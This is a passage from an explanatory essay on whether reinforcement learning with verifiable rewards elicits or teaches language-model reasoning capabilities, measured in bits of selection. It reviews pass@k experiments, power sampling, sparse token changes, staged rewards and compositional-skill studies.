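The probabilities also depend on the rule that turns the network's scores into text. The usual control is temperature. At temperature T, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Low temperatures favour tokens that are already likely.

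The count depends on the sampling temperature, even when the model's weights stay the same. Suppose a solution has 20 decision points, and at each one the right token has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 and one wrong token has 0.2. Getting all 20 right takes 6.4 bits at that temperature. At temperature 0.5, the right token's probability rises to 0.94 and the total falls to 1.7 bits. At temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the most likely token, the total is zero. If the right token at one decision point is instead the one with 0.2, choosing it takes 2.3 bits at temperature 1 and 4.1 bits at temperature 0.5, and at temperature 0 the sampler never chooses it.

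*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) sharpens the distribution over whole responses instead. Its target, the power distribution, raises the probability of each complete response to the power α and rescales, with α = 4 in the main experiments. This differs from sampling at temperature 1/4. Suppose first token A has a probability of 0.4 and leads to one certain continuation, while B has 0.6 and leads to two equally likely ones. At temperature 1/4, A has weight 0.4⁴ and B has 0.6⁴, so A's probability is 16%. Under the power distribution, B's weight is 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so A's probability is 61%. If A is correct, selecting it takes 1.3 bits under the model's own distribution, 2.6 at temperature 1/4 and 0.7 under the power distribution.

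Nobody can calculate the power distribution exactly, since rescaling requires a sum over all possible responses. Karan and Du approximated it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which builds a sample by repeatedly proposing changes and accepting or rejecting them. Their program extended the response in blocks of 192 tokens, up to 3,072, and tried ten revisions after each block. For each revision, it picked a random position, regenerated everything from there on, and accepted the new version with a probability that depended on how likely each version was under the base model. The method used no training, answer key or checker. On MATH500 it generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

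They compared it with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on mathematics (MATH500) and programming (HumanEval). The figures are percentages of problems solved with a single final answer.

| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
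| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

GRPO training used the MATH training problems, so HumanEval was outside its domain. The win over GRPO in the last row is not very informative, since GRPO had made that model worse than its base. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, low temperature alone provides 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gains.

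*Power-SMC* (2026) later introduced a much faster sampler with the same target, which matched or beat the original on 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that both kinds of sampler fail to reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In one run of the faster method with 64 parallel candidates, the final candidates came from only six distinct beginnings. A simpler procedure, which periodically keeps the partial responses that the base model finds most likely, reproduced most of the gains. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution more faithfully, those models were more accurate than low-temperature sampling only where the base model already suited the task fairly well.

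Zhang and colleagues also ran power sampling with a limit of 8,192 tokens. It scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling on MATH-500 for three base models, but showed no consistent gain on AIME. These results may differ from Karan and Du's partly because ordinary sampling here already used a temperature of 0.6. On AIME, power sampling also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. So power sampling doesn't generally reproduce the effects of reinforcement learning, but it does show that p can change a good deal while the weights stay fixed.

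Sampling settings have a natural default, temperature 1 with nothing cut off, which gives the distribution the model defines. This default is less natural for practical questions, since few people use models that way. Anyone who wants to know what users can get from a model should count under the settings those users have.

### The grain of the behaviour

Suppose a model assigns probability 1/2 to each token of a 1,000-token proof. Selecting that exact text takes 1,000 bits. If a quarter of the model's attempts at the theorem are valid proofs, selecting any valid proof takes 2 bits. The two figures are consistent because a proof can be written in so many ways. If every valid proof were as improbable as this one, there would be 2⁹⁹⁸ of them. A description between these two in specificity gives a count between 2 and 1,000 bits. For example, if one attempt in 20 is a valid proof by induction,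 selecting a valid proof by induction takes 4.3 bits.

For a single problem with an automatic checker, there is a fairly clear default, which is to define the behaviour as whatever the checker accepts. RLVR assigns its rewards on the same basis. If the behaviour of interest is a method rather than an answer, somebody has to decide which solutions use the same method, and there may be no agreed way to decide.

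The count also depends on how many tasks the person counting groups together. If a model answers each of 100 independent questions correctly half the time, getting one right takes 1 bit of selection and getting all 100 right takes 100 bits. Getting at least 60 right has a probability of 2.8%, so it takes 5.1 bits, and getting at least 50 right takes less than 1 bit. If training raises the success rate on each question to 99%, the count per question falls by just under 1 bit, while the count for all 100 together falls from 100 bits to 1.5. A person with a 10-bit threshold could therefore call the training elicitation using the count per question, or teaching using the joint count.

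The joint count also depends on whether the questions are asked in separate conversations or in one. In separate conversations, the attempts are independent, so the bits add up. In a single conversation, if one early choice of approach decides whether every answer is right, the joint count could be as low as 1 bit. There is also no default rule for whether to count a capability such as "can do algebra" as a hundred small behaviours or a single large one.

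### Does changing few tokens mean changing little?

The grain of the count matters for an influential argument about reinforcement learning (RL). In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) describe the effect of RL as "sparse policy selection, not capability learning". They took four pairs of base and RL-trained models and had each base model answer the MATH-500 problems at temperature 0. At every token, they checked which token the trained model ranked first given the same preceding text. The two models' choices differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions (the summary gives 1–3%). At those positions, the trained model's choice was, on average, a little below second in the base model's ranking. The summary also states that this choice was always among the base model's top five, but the paper's results list exceptions at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.

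They then generated responses from the base model and substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, but it had to, because at temperature 0 these substitutions produce the trained model's own response, apart from any rare exceptions that the rule leaves alone. The comparison with random substitutes is more informative, because random alternatives from the base model's top 20 did no better than the base model, which shows that it matters which token is substituted.

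Zhang and colleagues ran a version without this flaw. Their program used the trained model's top token where the two models' top choices differed, and otherwise sampled from the base model at temperature 0.6. On the AIME problems, this recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning while taking about 4% of tokens from the trained model. So a small share of tokens does appear to account for most of the gain.

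The further inference that "the model already had it" is weaker. A response of 1,000 tokens with changes at 3% of positions has 30 changes. If each is a choice among five equally likely options, one choice takes about 2.3 bits and all 30 take about 70 bits. A sampler would produce that particular sequence of choices about once in 10²¹ attempts. Specifying which 30 of the 1,000 positions to change would take about another 190 bits if nothing distinguished them. Akgül and colleagues have a good answer to the problem of where to make the changes, because the base model's own uncertainty is much higher at those positions, and a rule based on it finds most of them. But the rule doesn't determine which tokens to write there, and in that test the trained model still supplied them.

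Matching a more strongly trained model also seems to take more changes. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, inserted tokens from RL-trained models into the responses of the base model Qwen2.5-32B until its accuracy on AIME problems matched the trained model's. With a weaker trained model, this took 38 substitutions per response on the 2024 problems and 13 on the 2025 ones. With a stronger one, it took 280 and 230. Most of the trained models' top choices were among the base model's top three. At log₂ 3 bits per substitution, the totals range from about 21 to about 444 bits, though each substitution adds only about 1.6.

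These totals count the bits needed to select one particular response, and solving the problem may take fewer because other responses may succeed too. On 19 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues' base model failed all 16 attempts while the mixed procedure solved each at least once. The successful responses contained about 239 changed tokens each, which comes to 239 bits even at 1 bit per change. But three quarters of the changes were ordinary content words, including paraphrases, and many may have made no difference. In a separate run, the base model solved 31% of all 120 problems within 16 attempts and 62% within 256, so about 8 bits of selection were enough for many problems that 4 bits didn't solve.

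Akgül and colleagues have a second and better argument, which doesn't rely on counting tokens. They trained small add-ons to base models on the models' own right and wrong attempts at 50 problems, adjusting the choices only where the base model was uncertain. On MATH-500, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.8% to 50.2%, while a model trained with full reinforcement learning (RL) scored 49.6%. The same method brought Qwen2.5-7B to 70.6%, between two RL-trained models at 65.6% and 73.2%. This is evidence that the base model's own attempts contained most of what the training needed. The top-five ranking can't establish that, because the model may almost never complete a path even if every step in it looks likely.

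## What do experiments find when the line is set by a sampling budget?

The direct way to test whether a base model can solve a problem is to let it make many attempts and see whether any succeeds. Li and Liu's accessible support rests on sampling budgets of this kind, but they don't tie it to any one method of estimation. Wu and colleagues give a measurable version, in which a question is accessible to a model at resolution ε if a single attempt, under stated decoding settings, has a probability above ε of passing the checker. They can't observe that probability directly, so they draw n attempts at each question and define the model's empirical support as the set of questions with at least one pass.

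### A budget as a number of bits

A budget of 8,192 attempts puts the line at about 13 bits, but the line is imprecise. If all the attempts fail, the question may still take as few as 11.4 bits, at 95% confidence. If any attempt succeeds, we can be 95% confident only that the question takes fewer than 17.3 bits, because a harder question would yield a success in fewer than one in 20 runs of 8,192 attempts.

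| Attempts | Budget in bits | After no success, more than | After any success, fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| 256 | 8 | 6.4 | 12.3 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.4 | 14.3 |
| 8,192 | 13 | 11.4 | 17.3 |

Researchers have put the line in different places. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, suggest an ε between 0.01 and 0.001 (6.6 to 10 bits) and draw 256 attempts per question. Wu and colleagues draw up to 16,384 on some tasks. Both Wu and colleagues and Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, so their bit counts apply to those settings.

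The blur matters when comparing two models. Suppose a question takes 13 bits both before and after training. With 8,192 attempts each, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model succeeds and a 23% chance that only the base model does. The first result would count as a gain and the second as a loss, although nothing had changed. Chance produces such gains and losses equally often, so the number of questions a trained model gains is hard to interpret without the number it loses.

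### Base models overtake their trained successors

The current debate began with the pass@k experiments of Yue and colleagues. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RLVR-trained versions that other groups had released. They allowed 128 attempts per question on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the harder ones. They also tested programming and questions about images, where the starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

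The trained models scored higher with one attempt, in two cases by nearly 30 percentage points on AIME 2024. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. The crossovers therefore lie between about 3 and 10 bits of selection. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

Lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one new problem and failed four that the base model had solved.

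Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and these results are less one-sided than their summary suggests. With 256 attempts per question, all six trained models solved slightly more of MATH500 than the base model did (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On test problems similar to the training set, three of the six matched or slightly beat the base model's 69.1%. Longer training lowered the share of these problems solved within 256 attempts, from 69.1% at the start of a GRPO run to 63.9% at step 450, while accuracy at one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%.

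Trained models produce less varied outputs, which could explain why extra attempts help them less. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. It did slightly better at large k but still fell short of the base model. A penalty on KL divergence didn't preserve its coverage either. With a small penalty, accuracy at one attempt stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower.

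They got a different result with distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's solutions. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every sampling budget they tried.

### Gains and losses, question by question

A benchmark average can stay the same while the set of solved questions changes. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted questions by which of the two models solved them at least once. For most models, they used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts on mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 on factual, scientific, logical and programming questions. The OLMo row covers only mathematics, with 256 attempts.

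| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

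Losses outnumber gains in every row. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which came from an unusually long RLVR run, lost 175 questions and gained 48, a split far too uneven to be due to sampling chance. The evidence is weaker for some other models. A split at least as uneven as Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains would arise by chance about one time in three, and one at least as uneven as OLMo's about one time in seven.

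The trained models also had many more questions to lose than to gain. ProRL's base model had solved 2,563 questions and failed 841. The second version of ProRL lost 6.8% of the solved questions and gained 5.7% of the failed ones, so the rates were close even though coverage fell overall. The base model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before reinforcement learning began, so these figures don't describe reinforcement learning on a model that has only been pre-trained.

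Wu and colleagues also used Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checkers. On hard graph colouring, the base model succeeded on 12% of questions in one attempt and ProRL on 96%. With 2,048 attempts both reached 100%, so an 11-bit line would class this large improvement as elicitation. On a leg-counting task, ProRL led 28% to 4% at one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% at 1,024. ProRL-1.5B-v1 also trailed on AIME 2024 with 8,192 attempts, solving 83.3% of the problems while the base model solved 93.3%.

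On three tasks, ProRL kept its lead over the base model up to the largest budget shown. It solved 49.2% of the "boxnet" tasks within 16,384 attempts, against 34.5% for the base model. On puzzles about transforming a row of digits, it solved 68.0% within 2,048 attempts, against 57.0%. On colouring graphs with 20 vertices, it scored 100% at 4,096 attempts, against 90.1%. Part of this lead could come from formatting, since ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym and had learned the answer format its checker accepts. Wu and colleagues reduced this risk by clarifying the prompts and accepting more answer formats. They suggest that the remaining gains may come from combining steps the base model could already perform, but unreliably.

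Whether training counts as teaching a new capability on a given task can depend on how many attempts the base model gets. On a set of dice problems, the ProRL model solved every question within 32 attempts, while the base model solved 48% within 1,024 attempts and all of them within 8,192. Training therefore counts as teaching the model to solve about half of these problems if the line is at 10 bits (1,024 attempts), and none of them if it is at 13 bits (8,192 attempts).

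The exact budgets at which such gaps close are uncertain. If attempts are independent, each additional one should on average add no more to the score than the one before. The base model's score on 20-vertex graphs rose by 4 points between 512 and 1,024 attempts, so one would expect it to rise by at most 8 over the next 1,024, but it rose by 36. The dice scores contain a similar jump. Chance affects a few questions in any run but is unlikely to fully explain these jumps.

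Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with SFT and, separately, with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. Within 256 attempts, the SFT model solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six mathematics benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four. On Minerva, DAPO was ahead at one attempt, by 40.8% to 36.0%, but at 256 attempts SFT reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for distillation, and is what one would expect if SFT can use solutions that the model would rarely write itself.

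### Why rare successes disappear

Some questions become harder after training, which couldn't happen if training simply reweighted the correct answers to each question. Kim and colleagues attribute these losses to how GRPO uses its attempts. In a typical setup, the model makes eight attempts at each training question, and the algorithm compares them with one another. If all eight fail, the question has no influence on the update. A question the model solves once in 64 attempts produces a success in only 12% of these groups of eight. Easier questions therefore drive most updates, and a change to the weights that helps with them can make the right answer to a harder question even less likely.

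Their measurements fit this account. They grouped the MATH-500 test questions by how often a 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved them in 256 attempts. Of the questions it had solved 65 to 128 times, 83% moved into a higher group after training. Of those it had solved one to four times, 61% stayed in the same group and 17% dropped to zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a related point about questions that the base model never solves. Success on these questions would show that training had moved the boundary, but they give ordinary RLVR nothing to reinforce.

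A second experiment by Kim and colleagues complicates the idea that RLVR only makes existing successes more common. They fine-tuned the base model on up to eight of its own correct solutions to each training question, and test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they used the RL-trained model's solutions instead, accuracy rose to 74.2%, close to the RL-trained model's own 74.8%. They conclude that RLVR produced good responses that had been absent from the base model's outputs. The results show that the two sets of solutions differ in some way that matters for training, but the base model might still write solutions of the better kind occasionally, too rarely for a sample of eight to include many. Pass@k can't distinguish these possibilities, because it counts all correct solutions to a question equally.

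### How many successes are lucky guesses?

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that ignored the question and guessed at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average, so selecting a correct guess takes about 10 bits. It would pass 23% of the questions within 256 attempts, 64% within 1,024 and 99.97% within 8,192. Success within 8,192 attempts is therefore no evidence that a model can solve the problem.

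In Wu and colleagues' comparison at 8,192 attempts, the base model and ProRL both scored lower than this program would have. Models evidently don't guess uniformly, and tend to repeat the same wrong answers. Some do this more than others, which could bias the comparison. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 attempts per question on five mathematics benchmarks and measured the entropy of the final answers, which is higher when the answers are more scattered. ProRL's average was 0.66, about half the base model's 1.30. A model with more scattered answers will hit the right one by accident more often, so the base model may never have really solved some of the questions that training "lost".

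*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the number of successes behind some of these changes. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the number of AIME 2024 problems that a Qwen model solved within 1,024 attempts fell from 27 to 25. The base model had solved one of the two lost problems three times and the other once, while a random guesser would average one success on each. On AIME 2025, the number rose from 23 to 25. The trained model solved one of the two new problems once and the other 24 times. Of these four changes, only the one with 24 successes is clearly more than luck. A Gemma model's total on AIME 2025 fell from 20 problems to 18.

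Programming gives cleaner evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by accident. In the same study, a model trained on both mathematics and code gained 12 questions and lost 22. One lost question was a programming task that the base model had solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and it went from 1.4 bits to more than 8.4. The trained model succeeded 74 times on a different task that the base model never solved, which took that task from more than 8.4 bits to 3.8. Sampling chance cannot explain either change.

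Yue and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that their programming results follow the same trend as their mathematics results. They also ran two checks on AIME 2024. First, they had a base model answer without any reasoning and removed the questions it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. The curves for the remaining 18 questions looked much the same. Then they read the reasoning behind the rarest successes, on questions that a model solved more than 0% but less than 5% of the time. The base model had seven such questions. They set one aside as ambiguous and found at least one valid line of reasoning for five of the other six. For the trained model, they found one for four of six. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, they found one for 24 of 25 questions with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained model. Both models therefore solved most of these questions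 by valid reasoning at least once, but the AIME check covers too few questions to measure the difference between the models.

Judging the reasoning is also hard. As an example of correct reasoning, Yue and colleagues print a base model's solution to a question about how many residents of a town own all four items. The ownership figures add up to 2,024, but the solution gives 1,924. It then writes 805 for a sum that should be 905. The two errors cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so whether this attempt counts as a success depends on how strict the reader is about arithmetic.

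Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a different metric, CoT-Pass@K. It counts an attempt only if the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the model's written reasoning) are both correct. They conclude that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning and that the metric resolves the conflict between earlier studies. This is consistent with the suspicion that ordinary pass@k credits base models with lucky answers, but it conflicts with Yue and colleagues' manual reading, which found that the base model had at least as many valid rare successes as the trained one.

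Having a judge check the reasoning reduces the guessing problem but doesn't remove it at large budgets. Suppose a model guesses AIME answers at random and writes worthless reasoning, which the judge wrongly accepts one time in ten. The model passes about 10% of questions with 1,024 attempts and 56% with 8,192. A larger budget therefore requires a more accurate judge, and it also gives the judge more reasoning to read.

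### When an attempt includes searching for information

A model that uses tools can receive information during an attempt, so its budget includes rounds of interaction as well as attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may include up to T rounds. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model may have to look up who directed the film and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, it can't carry out this plan, though it may still know the answer from pre-training. A limit on rounds can therefore make the probability of a strategy exactly zero, in which case sampling more attempts won't make the strategy succeed.

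The experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a search tool that covered ten paragraphs per question. One copy learned by SFT on 200 expert examples of searching, and another by GRPO on the same 200 questions, with a reward for the correct answer. Each model was then tested on 100 questions of each of three types. "Bridge" questions require a second search that depends on the result of the first, while comparison questions require two independent searches. Mathematics questions, with no searching allowed, served as a control. The table gives the number of questions solved within 64 attempts, each of up to five rounds.

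| Questions | Base | SFT | RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the bridge questions, the RL-trained model did about as well as the base model with one attempt and pulled ahead as the number of attempts increased, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found. SFT gained three bridge questions and lost seven. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach new capabilities when a task requires a sequence of dependent searches.

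The result rests on few questions and a small budget. If training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The control gives an idea of the noise, since the SFT model gained five mathematics questions and lost none despite having trained only on searching. The comparison between RL and SFT on bridge questions is stronger, since the RL model solved nine that the SFT model didn't, while the SFT model solved only one that the RL model didn't.

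64 attempts correspond to only 6 bits, and failing all of them leaves open a success rate of up to 4.6%. Many of the crossovers in mathematics came at more than 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues formally define the capability boundary by what a model can solve with unlimited attempts, which amounts to formal support, and training can't expand that. But their finding only covers what the models solve within 6 bits. They also report that training mostly shifted the agent towards search strategies it already used and improved how it reasoned from the retrieved text, which fits elicitation about as well as teaching.

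### Four regimes

Li and Liu divide behaviours into four regimes by how a model could reach them. Their paper is an argument without experiments, but its categories help interpret these results.

A behaviour is in a basin if the base model regularly produces it under ordinary sampling, as with following a requested format. Training makes such behaviour more stable, and Li and Liu call this elicitation whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning. A behaviour is in the tail if it is rare in single attempts but appears within a larger sampling budget. They also count making it common as elicitation, but warn that this is easy to mistake for creation because the benchmark gains can be so large. Hard graph colouring fits this description, since the base model eventually solved every question.

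Other behaviours lie behind a barrier, a series of improbable intermediate steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes. Li and Liu argue that crossing a barrier requires changing how the model generates its attempts, for instance through search that saves promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps or information from tools. They count this as creating a capability. Finally, a behaviour is unsupported if the base model gives it zero probability. Training then needs new information, because there is nothing to reinforce and ordinary demonstrations don't cover the behaviour.

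The experiments can separate basins from tails fairly well by comparing one attempt with many, but they can't separate barriers from the far end of the tail, because the experimenter sees only a run of failures in both cases. Behaviours that Li and Liu would call unsupported also show up only as a run of failures.

Barriers and tails can have the same number of bits. Suppose one solution depends on a single choice with a probability of about one in a million, and another depends on ten successive choices, each with a probability of one in four. Both take about 20 bits, and a budget of 8,192 attempts will almost always miss both. But if something can check the intermediate steps, finding the second solution takes only about 40 attempts on average, four for each choice, while finding the first still takes about a million.

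## Can a series of small selections reach what one large selection cannot?

When something checks the intermediate steps of a long solution, the attempts needed at each step add up instead of multiplying. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. If only a complete solution earns a reward, finding one takes 33.2 bits of selection, or ten billion attempts on average. If training rewards each step and makes it reliable before moving on to the next, each step takes 3.3 bits, or about ten attempts, so the whole solution takes about 100 attempts.

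A series of small selections adds up to the same number of bits as one large selection, but how many attempts it saves depends on how reliable training makes each step. If training made the first nine steps fully reliable, a success at the tenth would take about ten attempts. If it raises them only to 90%, a success takes about 26 attempts, and at 50% it takes about 5,120.

Small improvements to individual steps can have a large effect on a long task. If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at each of 100 steps, its chance of completing the task is 10⁻²⁰⁰, or 664 bits. Raising one step's success rate from 1% to 99% takes at most 6.6 bits, and once every step is at 99%, the model completes the task about 37% of the time. If all 100 steps use the same skill, training that one skill is enough. At 90% per step, the model completes the task only about once in 38,000 attempts. Going from 90% to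 99% takes 0.14 bits per step but removes nearly 14 bits from the task as a whole.

### Dawkins's phrase

Richard Dawkins used similar arithmetic in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to explain how natural selection differs from pure chance. His target was the *Hamlet* line "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. A program that typed at random from 26 letters and a space would produce it about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, which corresponds to 133 bits. Dawkins's program instead started from a random string, made copies with occasional errors, kept the copy that most resembled the target, and repeated. He called this cumulative selection. In the runs he described, the program reached the phrase in 41 to 64 generations. With 100 copies per generation, 64 generations would involve 6,400 strings.

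The standard objection is that Dawkins built the answer into the scoring, since the program scored each copy by comparing it with the finished phrase. Dawkins himself acknowledged that evolution has no such distant target. The objection is right that all 133 bits came from this comparison, because the starting string and the copying errors were random. Choosing one copy out of 100 supplies at most 6.6 bits per generation, so the phrase should take at least 20 generations.

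This process depends on partial credit. If the program had scored only complete matches, nearly every copy would have scored zero and the search would again have needed 133 bits. Training on intermediate steps therefore needs a scorer that detects partial progress. The scorer may compare the model's steps with a known solution, as Dawkins's program did. It may also test partial results without containing a solution, for example by running a half-working program on several inputs. Then nobody needs to know the answer beforehand, but someone still has to provide a test that gives useful partial credit.

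### The verdict depends on how training is divided

Staged training causes a problem for any fixed threshold. Suppose the line between elicitation and learning is at 10 bits. The ten-step solution starts at 33 bits, so the training as a whole counts as learning. But suppose the developers save the model after each stage and treat the saved version as the base model for the next. Each stage then starts at 3.3 bits and counts as elicitation. The classification of the same training therefore depends on where the developers choose to divide it.

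The second description gives an odd result for the ten-digit number that somebody drew at random this morning. The number is also 33.2 bits away, and a reward that scored one digit at a time would lead the model to it in about 100 attempts. Each stage would fall well below the threshold and so count as elicitation. But the model can't have known the number beforehand, so the series of elicitations would have taught it a new fact.

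A defender of thresholds can reply that we should always count bits from the same starting model. This removes the contradiction, since ten small changes can add up to a large one. But the total number of bits is then a poor guide to whether training can reach the behaviour. Suppose one solution has ten stages of 3.3 bits, and another has nine stages of 1.5 bits and one of 20. Both total about 33 bits, but the first takes about 100 attempts and the second more than a million.

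Whether selection can reach a capability depends mainly on the largest single gap. The defender could therefore put the threshold on that gap instead of on the total, but its size depends on the intermediate rewards and practice problems developers can provide, as well as on the base model. For the ten-digit number, the largest gap is 3.3 bits if someone scores each digit and 33.2 bits if nobody does.

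### Learning to combine known skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. The researchers wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for instance by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first worked through examples with the definitions in view. The researchers kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to remember what each function did. They then trained it further on one group of functions and tested it on the other, without showing the definitions again.

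The test problems nested functions, as in func_16(func_15(x)). One version of the model was trained on single functions with reinforcement learning, and another was trained on pairs with reinforcement learning. A third was fine-tuned on its own correct solutions to the same pairs.

| Further training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
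| Fine-tuning on correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The starting distances were fairly short on average. Before reinforcement learning on pairs, the model solved about 5% of three-function problems and 1% of four-function problems, which correspond to 4.3 and 6.6 bits. Afterwards it solved about 30% and 15%. Some problems were further away than these averages. On five-function problems, a model that had practised both single functions and pairs beat its starting point by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024 attempts, or 10 bits of selection. So for roughly a quarter of these problems, 10 bits were enough only after training. The reward depended only on final answers. A curriculum bridged the gap: the model learned the functions, then pairs, and then extended the method to longer chains without further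 training.

After practice on single functions, the model solved far fewer combinations than the multiplication rule predicts. It reached about 90% on one function, so if its errors were independent, it would have solved 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. A combination therefore needed more bits than the sum of the bits for its parts. Yuan and colleagues found that models without reinforcement learning on pairs mostly ignored the combination, for instance by analysing only one of the functions. Reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated this error, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes about individual functions.

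A later study of data structures found the same asymmetry. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models for the same number of steps on either single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, or sequences of operations. Training on single operations often improved those operations but transferred poorly to sequences, whereas training on sequences generally improved both. The difference was greatest for tasks that required merging separate branches. In that setting, all models were nearly perfect on single operations, but the one trained only on single operations scored almost zero on longer tasks.

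He and colleagues explain this partly by compounding errors, as in the 100-step example. They also point out that a model working through a sequence reaches intermediate states it may never have seen when practicing single operations. A step can therefore be less reliable inside a long task than on its own, and when it is, multiplying the success rates of isolated steps underestimates the bits of selection.

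Earlier results were mixed. On *OMEGA (2025)*, a set of synthetic mathematics problems, models often exceeded 69% on individual skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed when a problem needed two skills together. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found better transfer in programming. They trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate problems for features such as gravity and a moving container. On several combinations of these features that were absent from training, its success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70%. They suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because a program can often join existing modules, whereas the mathematics problems may require a new line of reasoning. The model still solved almost no problems with qualitatively different motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

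### When the base model never succeeds

Llama could already solve some of the combined problems before reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues also studied a case where the base model had no recorded successes. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for its solutions. In one family of problems, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours.

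Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems with 128 attempts each. If all 12,800 attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that its average success rate was below 0.023%, which corresponds to more than 12 bits of selection. An individual problem could still have required as few as 5.4 bits. GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress because it had no successes to reinforce.

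The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. This gave the model something to improve, but the reward levelled off after about 100 training steps, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. One possible reason is that partial credit doesn't always indicate progress. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is correct. When the researchers switched back to the pass/fail reward, success stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

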